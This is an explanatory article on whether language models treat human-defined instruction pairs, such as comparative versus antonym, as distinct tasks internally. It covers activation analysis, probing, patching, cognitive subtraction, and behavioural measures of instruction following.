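# Human-defined task distinctions and task similarity inside language models

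## Background: instructions, queries and what can be read inside a model

A language model is a program that takes text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. To study how these models follow instructions, researchers often hold one part of a prompt fixed, change another, and observe how the model's answer or internal computation changes.

The right answer to the adjective "tall" is "taller" after the instruction "Given an adjective, state its comparative form", but "short" after "Given an adjective, state its antonym". Both instructions come from *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models represent instructions; "tall" is an illustration added here. The *query* is the item a prompt asks about, and the *instruction* is the part that specifies what to do with it. Two tasks form a *contrastive task pair* if they have the same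 queries but different instructions that call for different answers.

Anyone who reads English will count two tasks here, but it is less obvious in what sense the model is doing two tasks. A competent model gives two different answers, but that isn't enough to show that it is doing two tasks. A pocket calculator also gives different answers to 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and nobody would say that it had changed tasks. The case is harder with 2 + 3 and 2 × 3, and one would probably want to open the calculator and see whether both calculations run through the same parts.

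### Three senses of "task"

The word "task" has several meanings, one of which is a mapping from inputs to outputs. *Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019) defines a language task as a mapping in which the inputs, the outputs or both contain natural language. A dataset is a set of example pairs $\{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)\}$ in which $y = \mathcal{L}(x)$ for every pair, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the mapping. Under this definition, the antonym task is a long list of pairs, such as tall and short or hot and cold.

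A mapping is easy to test by checking answers against it, but any finite list of examples fits more than one rule. Adding "-er" to a word and forming its comparative give the same answers for "tall", "fast" and "cold", but different answers for "good". *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) gives a similar example. Suppose that in a dataset of yes-or-no questions about pictures, the true statements are exactly those that mention giraffes. A model could then match the mapping on every example without using the pictures, which is quite different from what the dataset's makers wanted.

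"Task" can also mean the words of the instruction. This sense used to matter less because, as *Learning from Task Descriptions* (2020) points out, the older method of training a model on examples of one task throws away the task's definition once the dataset exists. The paper proposed giving the model a written description along with each input, which is close to how people now use language models every day. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) sorted the written definitions in a large collection of language tasks into eight types of content, all of which describe the input, the action or the output. By that scheme, the two adjective instructions have the same input ("given an adjective") and the same action ("state"), and differ only in the output.

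Differently worded instructions can describe nearly the same mapping. "Give the opposite of this adjective" and "state its antonym", for example, call for much the same answers. Researchers use this to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the words, by writing a *paraphrase set* of many rewordings of one instruction. One instruction can also fit several mappings, because many adjectives have more than one acceptable antonym.

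Finally, a task can be a purpose that a person has in mind. Schlangen's 2020 paper distinguishes tasks that are useful to consumers, such as translation, from tasks that produce a linguist's annotations and from benchmark tasks, which are valuable only as tests of some ability. People disagree about purposes more than one might expect. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) asked 46 practitioners to rate, on a scale from 1 to 6, how clearly and consistently the field defines eight familiar tasks. No task got a 6 from everybody. Scores ranged from 2 to 6 for both sentiment analysis (judging the attitude a text expresses) and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Forming comparatives is a much more clearly defined task than sentiment analysis, so people presumably disagree less about it, but the survey is a reason not to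 treat people's task names as a fixed standard for measuring a model.

A task name such as "antonym", which a researcher writes above a column of results, is a *human label*. It usually combines a wording, a set of expected answers and an idea of the ability being tested, but only the wording is in the prompt. The model receives the prompt as one continuous sequence of text, and the researcher decides which part counts as the instruction and which as the query.

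### From tokens to activations

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied models of two sizes, the smaller of which has sixteen layers, numbered 0 to 15.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside models, usually describe this process in terms of the *residual stream*: the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer's work as two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

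$$\mathbf{x}^{l,\text{mid}} = \mathbf{x}^{l} + \mathbf{h}^{l}_{\text{attn}}(\mathbf{x}^{l})$$

$$\mathbf{x}^{l+1} = \mathbf{x}^{l,\text{mid}} + \mathbf{h}^{l}_{\text{ffn}}(\mathbf{x}^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{l}$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{attn}}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{ffn}}$ is the contribution of its feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Each part of the model adds its contribution to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of these contributions. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

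*Attention heads* are the components that move information from one position to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, \mathbf{x}_j \mathbf{W}_{OV}$$

The weight $a_{i,j}$ sets how much position $j$ contributes, and the matrix $\mathbf{W}_{OV}$ sets what the head carries over from there. (The literature on attention also uses the word "query", for one of the vectors behind these weights. That has nothing to do with the query in a prompt.)

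The condition $j \le i$ under the sum means that information flows only forwards through the text, which is useful for studying instructions. If the instruction comes before the query, then what the model computes at the *final instruction token* depends only on the instruction, because the query "tall" comes later. Both adjective instructions end in a full stop, so the vectors at that position start out identical. Any difference between them in later layers must have come from the earlier words through attention heads.

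An *activation* is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. Most evidence about how a model represents a task comes from activations and what researchers can do with them.

### Comparing, decoding and swapping activations

The simplest thing to do with two activations is to measure how alike they are. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

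$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert} = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, which makes them look nearly identical.

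A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations. For two labels it is often a logistic regression, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) writes as

$$P(y = 1 \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{W})$$

The probe multiplies each number in the activation $\mathbf{x}$ by a learned weight, adds the results, and uses the function $\sigma$ to convert the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher fits the weights on some of the activations and tests the probe on the rest. Suppose one instruction always produces activations near (3, 4) and another always produces activations near (4, 3). A probe with weights 1 and −1 subtracts the second number from the first and tells the two groups apart every time. Their cosine similarity is about 0.96, so a model's activations can be nearly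 the same by that measure and still be perfectly distinguishable.

Ferrando and colleagues stress that a probe's high accuracy shows a correlation between activations and labels, not that the model uses the information to produce its answer. The probe may also learn the classification by itself if its input is rich enough. One check they describe is to train the same kind of probe on randomized labels and measure its accuracy.

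*Activation patching* tests more directly whether a model uses information, because the researcher changes the computation and observes the result. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains it with three runs. In the first, the model answers a question while the researcher stores its activations. In the second, the researcher alters the prompt so that the answer changes, here to "Berlin". The third run uses the altered prompt again, but with one activation copied in from the first run. If the original answer returns, that is evidence that the component carries information the answer depends on.

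For the adjectives, one could run the comparative prompt and copy in an activation taken from the final instruction token of the antonym prompt. If the answer for "tall" changed from "taller" to "short", the activation would have carried information about which task to do, and later layers would have used it. If the answer didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the information might be elsewhere, and Ferrando and colleagues note that components downstream of an intervention sometimes compensate for it.

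### Base and post-trained models

The choice of model also matters. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. A *post-trained* model has had further training to make it follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The models in *Patches of Nonlinearity* belong to the OLMo 2 family, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how they are post-trained. The process begins with supervised fine-tuning on 939,104 example prompts and their responses. Direct preference optimization then trains the model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning follows, using problems whose answers a program can check.

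Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared the base model with the versions produced by fine-tuning and preference training. Each version was trained from the previous one, so a difference between them suggests an effect of the training in between. A base model might well distinguish between two instructions internally but still be poor at acting on the distinction, so a result about one version may not hold for another.

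### Where the question comes from

The question in this form comes from the limitations section of *Patches of Nonlinearity*. The paper's contrastive pairs use human-defined distinctions, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues concede that this "does not guarantee" that a language model will treat them as different tasks. They suggest choosing the contrasts instead by how similar the tasks are inside the model, for example by measuring distances between the activations for individual prompts. They leave that analysis to others.

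If two tasks use the same attention heads, the model might be reusing its machinery for two tasks, or the two might be a single task in the model's computation (do something to an adjective) with a setting that varies. The human labels can't show which interpretation is right, because the experiment assumed that the tasks were distinct.

"Perceive" is a loaded word for a program. In what follows it stands only for measurable differences in behaviour or computation, with no suggestion of awareness. Even so, it needs narrowing, because *some* difference always exists. Two instructions with different words produce different vectors from the first layer on, and if the answers differ then something in the computation behind them must differ too. The same holds for two wordings of one instruction. What is worth knowing is what kind of difference there is, and whether it is larger than the difference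 that a mere rewording makes. There are at least six places to look:

- The answers: whether the model responds differently to the same query under the two instructions, and in the way that each instruction calls for.
- The separability of the activations: whether a probe can tell from an activation which task the prompt set.
- The distance between activations: whether two tasks lie further apart than two wordings of one task.
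- Vectors that carry a task: whether a researcher can take a vector from one prompt, insert it into another, and get the model to perform the first prompt's task.
- The components: whether the two tasks depend on the same attention heads and the same *circuit*, meaning the set of components and connections that a model uses to perform a task.
- Transfer: whether training the model on one task changes how well it does the other.

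## Contrastive task pairs: changing the instruction and keeping the query

Before looking in any of these six places, a researcher has to choose two tasks to compare. The contrastive design is one way to choose them, and it settles quite a lot in advance.

To state the design exactly, let $X$ be a list of queries and let $i_A$ and $i_B$ be two instructions. Write $A(x)$ for the set of answers that a competent person would accept for the query $x$ under $i_A$, and $B(x)$ for the set they would accept under $i_B$. (These are sets because an adjective like "big" has more than one good antonym.) The two tasks form a contrastive pair over $X$ if

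$$A(x) \cap B(x) = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

which means that no answer is right under both instructions. "Taller" is the comparative of "tall" and could never pass as its antonym.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues wanted prompts that varied as little as possible apart from the instruction. If one prompt asked for the antonym of "tall" and another asked for the colour of a crow, any difference in the activations might come from the change of query word rather than the change of task.

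### The tasks in the 2026 study

Their study has two contrastive pairs, one about adjectives and one about animals. The example answers below are illustrations.

| Task | Instruction | Words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | "Given an adjective, state its comparative form." | 7 | tall: taller |
| Antonym | "Given an adjective, state its antonym." | 6 | tall: short |
| Colour | "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color." | 9 | crow: black |
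| Can it fly | "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." | 14 | crow: yes |

Bigoulaeva and colleagues generated the tasks with ChatGPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and checked every sample by hand. Each task has about 200 samples. They ran the tasks on six OLMo 2 models, covering the base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions at roughly 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Because of memory limits, they ran their most detailed analysis, which traces how information travels from single tokens to the answer, only on the 1B models.

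The study also uses four tasks from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. The model judges whether a sentence interprets a metaphor correctly, decides whether a reply means yes or no, counts the objects listed in a sentence, or picks the sarcastic one of two statements. These tasks help show whether a finding extends beyond adjectives and animals. They aren't contrastive pairs, though, because each has its own queries, so comparing any two mixes the effect of the instruction with that of the query.

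### From two instructions to two tasks

It is tempting to go straight from a contrastive pair to the conclusion that the model has two tasks in it. Written out, the reasoning would be something like this:

1. The query is identical in both prompts.
2. The two instructions ask for different things.
3. The correct answers differ.
4. The model follows the instructions.
5. So the model represents two tasks.

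The design guarantees that the query's text is identical, but not that the model processes it the same way. The instruction comes before the query, so attention heads can bring information from the instruction into the vectors at the word "tall" from the first layer onwards. The model might therefore process "tall" differently when it is about to give an antonym.

The instructions specify different tasks because of what they mean in English, and the argument relies on the human label here. The claim about correct answers is easier to check, and the researchers reviewed it manually. Whether a model follows the instructions has to be tested, whatever prompts are chosen. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested this because a model that can't do a task may not represent the instruction at all. Most of their models passed on most tasks.

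Suppose, then, that all four premises hold. If $M(i, x)$ is the model's answer to query $x$ under instruction $i$, they establish that

$$M(i_A, x) \neq M(i_B, x)$$

A contrastive pair can show that the answer depends on the instruction, but not how. The model could use two routines, or one routine with a setting that varies. It might even form no separate representation of the instruction, and combine "antonym" with "tall" only when it has to answer, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues call "just-in-time" processing. Their patching experiments suggest "eager" processing instead, in which the model builds a representation of the instruction before it reaches the query. But that representation could still be a setting for one routine.

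A numerical example shows how far the conclusion goes beyond the premises. Suppose a model is given the whole numbers from 1 to 100 as queries, once with the instruction "multiply this number by 3" and once with "multiply this number by 4". The queries are identical, the instructions require different calculations, the correct answers always differ, and a competent model gets them right. By the same reasoning, the model represents two tasks here, a third for "multiply this number by 5", and so on without end. If every multiplier counts as a task, the conclusion is true but adds nothing to the observation that the answers differ. If "two tasks" means more than that, the argument needs evidence from inside the model.

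This gap affects only part of the 2026 study. To find where a model holds information about an instruction, the researchers compared each full prompt with a version in which a filler token replaced the instruction. They did this one task at a time, so these results don't depend on whether comparatives and antonyms are separate tasks for the model. The gap matters much more for their claim that different instructions select different circuits, which depends on comparing the tasks with each other.

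### What still varies

The two adjective instructions make a tight comparison because they differ only in their last word or two. Both begin "Given an adjective, state its"; one ends with "comparative form" and the other with "antonym". Because the model passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, every activation up to and including "its" is the same in both prompts.

A drawback of this tightness is that the task and the word for it change together. A difference at the final full stop could reflect what the model is about to do, or only that it has just read "antonym". Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore also made 200 paraphrases of each instruction, asking for variety in syntax, style and complexity. This makes the task less dependent on any one phrasing, although there are probably few natural ways to ask for an antonym without using "antonym" or "opposite".

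The animal pair is much less closely matched. The instructions diverge after "Given an animal, state", and the flying instruction is five words longer than the colour instruction. It also has a second sentence, which complicates any comparison at the final instruction token. Counting tokens from 0, the colour instruction ends at position 10, while the flying instruction's first sentence ends at position 11 and its second at position 19. Comparing the two final tokens therefore means comparing a full stop right after a task description with one after a request about format. When the researchers traced the paths through the 1B models that contributed most to the answer, more of them started at the full stop at position 11 than at the one at position 19. They attribute this to the first sentence already being a complete instruction, which the second only supplements.

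The answer format differs as well. One animal task calls for a colour and the other for "yes" or "no". A common measure of how much is at stake in a choice is its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th possible answer. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of at most 1 bit, while a choice among eight equally common colours has an entropy of 3 bits. Brain researchers face the same difficulty. *An information theory account of cognitive control* (2014) points out that they almost never quantify the amount of information in the two conditions they compare, even though a difference in computational load could account for the difference in brain activity.

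Format can have a large effect on a language model's internal representations. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied *function vectors*, which are built from the outputs of attention heads and make a model perform a task. The vectors they extracted for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. Their prompts taught the task by examples, so the result may not carry over exactly to instructions. Still, if a change of format can separate the vectors for one concept this much, a large internal difference between "colour" and "can it fly" is weak evidence that the model distinguishes colour from flight. Rewording the instructions doesn't solve this problem, because a faithful paraphrase of the flying instruction would presumably still ask for a yes or a no.

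For these reasons, the adjective pair is the better test of whether a model separates two tasks, and the animal pair is more useful for checking that a result isn't specific to adjectives.

### How often two tasks agree

The definition of a contrastive pair requires that the two tasks never share a correct answer on the chosen queries. Many pairs of tasks fall short of that, and it is useful to measure by how much. The *agreement rate* of two tasks over a list of queries is the share of queries for which at least one answer is right under both:

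$$\text{agreement}(A, B; X) = \frac{\text{number of } x \in X \text{ with } A(x) \cap B(x) \neq \varnothing}{\text{number of queries in } X}$$

A contrastive pair has an agreement rate of 0. "State the antonym" and "state the opposite" aren't a contrastive pair, because "short" is a good answer to "tall" under both and their rate is close to 1. Most people would call them two wordings of one task. But a linguist who reserves "antonym" for qualities that come in degrees, like hot and cold, would see two slightly different mappings, since they would accept "alive" as the opposite of "dead" but not as its antonym.

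The size of a change to the instruction doesn't show whether the task has changed. Replacing "antonym" with "opposite" changes one word, and replacing it with "comparative form" changes hardly more, but only the second replacement changes the list of correct answers, which a person supplies.

The instructions "State the capital city of this country" and "State the largest city of this country" are a harder case because they differ but often have the same answer.

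| Country | Capital city | Largest city | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo | yes |
| France | Paris | Paris | yes |
| Egypt | Cairo | Cairo | yes |
| Mexico | Mexico City | Mexico City | yes |
| Kenya | Nairobi | Nairobi | yes |
| Peru | Lima | Lima | yes |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | no |
| Turkey | Ankara | Istanbul | no |
| Brazil | Brasília | São Paulo | no |
| Canada | Ottawa | Toronto | no |

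The two tasks agree on six countries out of ten, so the agreement rate is 0.6. This rate depends heavily on which countries are included. For Australia, Turkey, Brazil and Canada alone, it is 0, and the two instructions form a contrastive pair. For the other six it is 1, and nobody could tell from correct answers which instruction a model had received. Whether two tasks contrast therefore depends on both the instructions and the queries. If the tasks have different answers for at least one query, a researcher can always get a contrastive pair by keeping only the queries where the answers differ.

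Similar tasks can also have a low agreement rate. Multiplying by 3 and multiplying by 4 have an agreement rate of 0 over the numbers from 1 to 100, and so do "state the antonym" and "state the antonym in capital letters", if capitals count as part of the answer. A researcher can use the rate to work out how often the answers can reveal which task a model is doing, but it doesn't measure how similar the tasks are beyond whether their answers match.

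Task pairs that agree on only some queries can help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the answer. In a strict contrastive pair, changing the task always changes the answer, so activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, may differ only because one run is about to produce "taller" and the other "short". With Japan as the query, both runs are about to produce "Tokyo", so any remaining difference can't come from the answer. A model that ignored the instruction might also say "Tokyo", so researchers need Australia and Turkey to check that the model follows the instruction. They can then use Japan and France to hold the answer constant. Another solution is to look at the final instruction token, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues do, because the model can't have settled on an answer before it reaches the query. However, it may already have information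 about the format.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same images of shapes, digits and colours, and varied how much the two classifiers' tasks overlapped. This applies the contrastive design to training instead of prompting, with the image as the query and the labels as the instruction. At the lowest level of overlap, one classifier learned to name the shape (8 classes) and the other the digit (10 classes). At the middle level, the tasks shared one attribute, for example when one classifier learned shape and digit and the other learned shape and colour. At the highest level, both learned all three attributes. Across their experiments, which also included other datasets and small language models, greater task overlap generally went with more similar representations. But in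 the shared-image set, the number of classes also rises with overlap, from about ten to 800, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

### Cognitive subtraction

Brain researchers have relied on a similar inference for decades. In *cognitive subtraction*, they measure brain activity during two tasks, subtract one measurement from the other, and attribute the difference to a mental process that only one of the tasks requires. In *Modules and brain mapping*, Friston and Price (2011) trace the method to the nineteenth-century physiologist Donders and report that most early brain-mapping studies used some elaboration of it.

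The experiment closest to a contrastive task pair is probably the one in *Mapping Neural Interactivity onto Regional Activity* (Jennings, McIntosh and Kapur, 1998). Twelve people looked at nouns on a screen while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. In one task they decided whether each noun named something living, and in the other whether it contained the letter "a". Both tasks called for a yes or a no, and the answers could be the same for a given noun ("cat" gets a yes in both). Subtracting the brain activity in the letter task from the activity in the meaning task was supposed to leave the activity that belongs to processing a word's meaning.

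Such a subtraction assumes *pure insertion*, which means that a process can be added to a task without changing the existing processes or triggering new ones. Jennings and colleagues could test this because their participants did each task in three ways, by clicking a mouse, speaking, or silently thinking the answer. If pure insertion held, the subtraction should have left the same pattern each time, but the patterns differed. One region at the front left of the brain was more active for meaning in all three conditions, but the increase was largest with the mouse and very small with silent thought. Many other regions appeared in one condition but not in another. The arbitrary choice of response method had therefore changed what looked like the brain activity for meaning.

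Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, had already argued that pure insertion is not valid for the way brains carry out cognitive processes. Their remedy was a *factorial design*, in which the researcher varies two things independently and measures every combination. Their own experiment crossed recognising an object with retrieving its name. Some invented numbers help to show what they found. Suppose that activity in a region is 10 when a person does neither, 10 when they only retrieve a name, 14 when they only recognise an object, and 17 when they do both. A researcher with only the last two measurements would subtract 14 from 17 and credit name retrieval with 3 units. Yet retrieval without recognition adds nothing. The 3 units are an *interaction*, an effect that one process has only in the presence of the other:

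$$(17 - 14) - (10 - 10) = 3$$

In the real experiment, retrieving names strongly altered the response to objects in a region low in the temporal lobe, although retrieval alone didn't activate that region. Looking back in 2011, Friston and Price called the belief that one could attribute an activation to the added process "our first misconception".

*Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* (2017) combined observations of healthy people and of a patient with a very selective memory deficit, and concluded that the logic of subtraction works at least for short-term memory of speech sounds. It seems that pure insertion holds for some processes and fails for others, and that a researcher with only two conditions can't tell which case applies.

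Subtracting activations may not isolate one process in a language model, because each layer applies non-linear operations to the sum it receives, so what one layer does can depend on what an earlier one added. The patching experiments of Bigoulaeva and colleagues found interactions of this kind between layers. Subtraction might still be safer in language models than in brains. A researcher can record every activation exactly and get the same result by running the same prompt again. The residual stream is a running sum, and the layers run strictly in order, whereas Jennings and colleagues attribute the failure of additivity in brains partly to feedback between regions. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) subtracted the activations for inputs without an instruction from those for inputs with it, and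 used the difference to steer models. Their success shows that the difference is useful, but not that it isolates one process.

A contrastive task pair is weaker than classic subtraction in one respect. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025), a primer on another brain-imaging method, describes the standard design as two conditions that have similar inputs and outputs, such as a button press, but involve different processing. In a contrastive pair, the instruction changes the input, and the answers differ by definition.

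The factorial remedy carries over quite easily. For the animals, one could cross the subject of the question with the format of the answer:

| | Open answer | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | State its typical colour. | State whether it is typically black. |
| Movement | State how it usually gets around. | State whether it can fly. |

The original animal pair uses only the top left and bottom right cells, so subject and format change together. With all four cells, a researcher can measure the difference between colour and movement once with open answers and once with yes-or-no answers. If the two differences are similar, the format isn't producing them. If they diverge, the model's distinction between colour and movement depends on the answer format, which the original pair couldn't show.

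## Different answers: telling tasks apart by behaviour

Two instructions differ behaviourally for a model if replacing one with the other changes the distribution of its answers to the same queries. This is the weakest sense in which a model can treat two tasks as different, and it concerns only the model's output. The definition refers to a distribution because a model assigns probabilities to possible answers, so repeated sampling may produce several answers to a query such as "tall".

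### Measuring the difference

Let $P$ be the distribution of answers to a query under one instruction, $Q$ the distribution under the other, and $M$ the average of the two. A standard measure of how far apart $P$ and $Q$ are is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which uses the entropy $H$ from the previous section:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H(M) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

It is 0 bits if the two distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no answer in common. Averaging it over all the queries gives one number for a pair of instructions.

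Here are some invented probabilities for the query "tall":

| Instruction | "taller" | "short" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State its comparative form. | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.469 |
| State its antonym. | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.469 |
| State its opposite. | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.722 |

The average of the first two rows is an even split, with an entropy of 1, so the divergence between comparative and antonym is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53. The average of the last two rows is 0.15 and 0.85, with an entropy of 0.610, and the divergence between "antonym" and "opposite" is only about 0.014. This smaller divergence is a baseline for the larger one, because any rewording is likely to shift the answers a little. With a set of paraphrases for each task, a researcher can subtract the average divergence between wordings of the same task from the average divergence between wordings of different tasks. If the result is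 clearly above zero, the model's answers depend on more than the phrasing.

Divergence is more informative about models that make mistakes, because a competent model's divergence adds nothing to what the researcher already knows from the answer key. In a contrastive pair, no answer is right under both instructions, so a model that gives only acceptable answers has a divergence of exactly 1 on every query. This is as true of multiplying by 3 and multiplying by 4 as it is of comparatives and antonyms. For the ten capital and largest cities, a perfect model would average 0.4, which is 1 minus the agreement rate of 0.6.

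### Right answers and answers of the right type

A large divergence doesn't show that the model followed either instruction. A model that answered "banana" to every comparative prompt and "seven" to every antonym prompt would get the maximum divergence. The answers therefore need scoring as well, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues did in two ways.

*Exact-match accuracy* is the share of answers that are identical to the expected one. It can mark an acceptable antonym wrong, because nobody can list them all. *Instructional accuracy* is the share of answers that are of the right type, even if they are wrong. GPT-5-nano, which also generated the tasks, judges this from the instruction and the answer, and outputs "yes" or "no". The answer must be an English adjective in the comparative form for the comparative task, an adjective in its ordinary form for the antonym task, and the name of a colour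 for the colour task.

If a model is asked for a crow's colour and answers "white", it is wrong but has evidently attempted the colour task. If it answers "a large black bird that eats carrion" or "yes", it has failed in a different way. Exact-match scoring treats all three answers as equally wrong. The distinction matters for studying internal representations because a model that cannot give a crow's colour correctly may still represent the colour task.

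Most of the OLMo 2 models scored above 50% on this measure for most tasks. That is a fairly low threshold, since nearly half the answers could still be of the wrong type. The criteria are also loose. As the antonym criterion is worded, a model that answered "high" for "tall", or repeated "tall", would pass. Instructional accuracy can separate the two adjective tasks, because "taller" isn't in the ordinary form and "short" isn't a comparative, but it can't separate giving antonyms from giving synonyms.

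The judge can also make mistakes. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a test of how well models follow unusual instructions, started with a judge that matched human-verified scores 88% of the time. Choosing the judge model and its prompts separately for each type of instruction raised this to 98%. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that a judge rating answers one at a time detected a 3.5% drop in quality where a judge comparing answers in pairs detected 23%. Deciding whether a word names a colour is much easier than rating a long answer, so such errors are probably rarer in the 2026 adjective and animal tasks.

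### When models ignored the instruction

Several years ago, there was good evidence that models often did the same thing whatever the instruction was. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this with natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than thirty prompt templates. Some described the task correctly, some described a different task (such as judging whether the text was sports news), and others contained an irrelevant remark about overboiling fish stock.

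After seeing labelled examples, models from 235 million to 175 billion parameters did about as well with the irrelevant templates as with the proper ones. This is somewhat weaker evidence against the models' understanding of instructions than it seems, because labelled examples can reveal the task by themselves, and a person might learn to disregard the instruction too.

Their results without examples are harder to explain away. T0++, a model trained on many written prompts, scored 78% on inference when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, exactly what it scored with a proper inference prompt. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that was judging grammar would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. (Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal answers, though. Two sets of yes-or-no answers that are each wrong on 22% of the questions could differ on up to 44% of them.)

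The prompts still affected the models' performance. On average, the models did much worse when the template had no words, and they were very sensitive to the words they had to answer with. For one model, reversing the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22.2 percentage points after 32 examples. T0++ was a partial exception to the general finding, since without examples its average scores differed significantly between proper templates and every other kind.

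Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by giving the same kinds of prompt to people recruited online. For the misleading prompts, they chose sentences so that the stated task and the inference task always had opposite answers, making each item a contrastive pair as defined here. In one item, a passage explained that male rabbits are bucks and female rabbits are does, and the sentence after it was "A female rabbit is called a buck". Participants had to say whether the passage and the sentence had many similar words. The right answer is "yes", but someone judging inference would say "no".

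People mostly did the task they were told to do. On a prompt that asked whether one sentence paraphrased another, they scored 0 on inference, as they should if they followed the prompt, while T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 still came closest to the human pattern, but its results varied a lot from prompt to prompt. On a prompt with an irrelevant remark in place of an instruction, people scored 0.79 on inference and the models scored between 0.67 and 0.83. Since people also do well with an irrelevant instruction, a model's doing so doesn't show that it fails to understand instructions. Misleading prompts are a better test of that understanding, and most of these models failed it.

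In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a model with 770 million parameters on instructions for a large collection of tasks and tested it on new ones. In one version of the training and test data, they cut each task's definition down to a list of the possible answer labels, or removed it entirely if the task called for free text. The model did almost as well as with the full definitions. On the classification tasks, guessing at random from the correct list of labels scored 42.6%, while a model trained on one example per task scored 43%. That training had raised the share of answers in the correct format from 27% to 97%, which probably accounts for most of the gain in score.

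This exposes a weakness of instructional accuracy. A program that guessed "yes" or "no" at random for the flying task would always give an answer of the right type. When the type specifies only the answer's format, the measure can show that a model has picked up the format but not that it has picked up the question.

Kung and Peng later got a more encouraging result with Alpaca, a model trained on more varied instructions. With the cut-down definitions, its score on free-text tasks, which measures overlap with a reference answer, fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Its score on classification tasks fell less, from 45.1% to 41.7%. So Alpaca was using at least some of the information in the definitions.

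### Newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the problem persists in a different form. *Inverse IFEval* has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, with instructions that go against the habits a model gets from post-training. One type asks for advice in a format that models rarely use, and another asks for deliberately wrong answers. The second type is close to a contrastive pair, because "answer this" and "answer this incorrectly" can accompany the same question but share no acceptable answer.

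The English scores ranged from 75.66 for OpenAI's o3-high to 30.43 for a small Qwen3 model. Versions that reason at length before answering usually did better. The largest Qwen3 model, for example, scored 54.22 with this reasoning and 40.28 without it. When asked for deliberately wrong answers, o3-mini scored 93.91 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0, so some models of mid-2025 could clearly drop a strong habit when told to, while others never did. These scores can't be compared directly with those of 2021, because the tasks and scoring are different, but a score in the nineties is hard to reconcile with the idea that instructions hardly matter.

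Newer models can also react strongly to changes that shouldn't matter much. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) labelled the options in the same multiple-choice questions with letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and accuracy fell significantly under some label styles. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues told models to avoid a single punctuation mark or common word. Across seven instruction-tuned models, answers lost 14% to 48% of their comprehensiveness, while base models showed no systematic decline.

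Banning commas can greatly change a model's answer to a question about home insurance, even though the person asking would still consider it the same task. T0++ did the opposite, giving similar answers where people see two tasks. Differences in behaviour can therefore disagree with human labels in both directions. The size of a difference also depends on which features of an answer the researcher counts. Someone who records only whether the answer is correct might see no change after the comma ban, while someone who compares whole texts would see a large one.

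### Asking the model which things are similar

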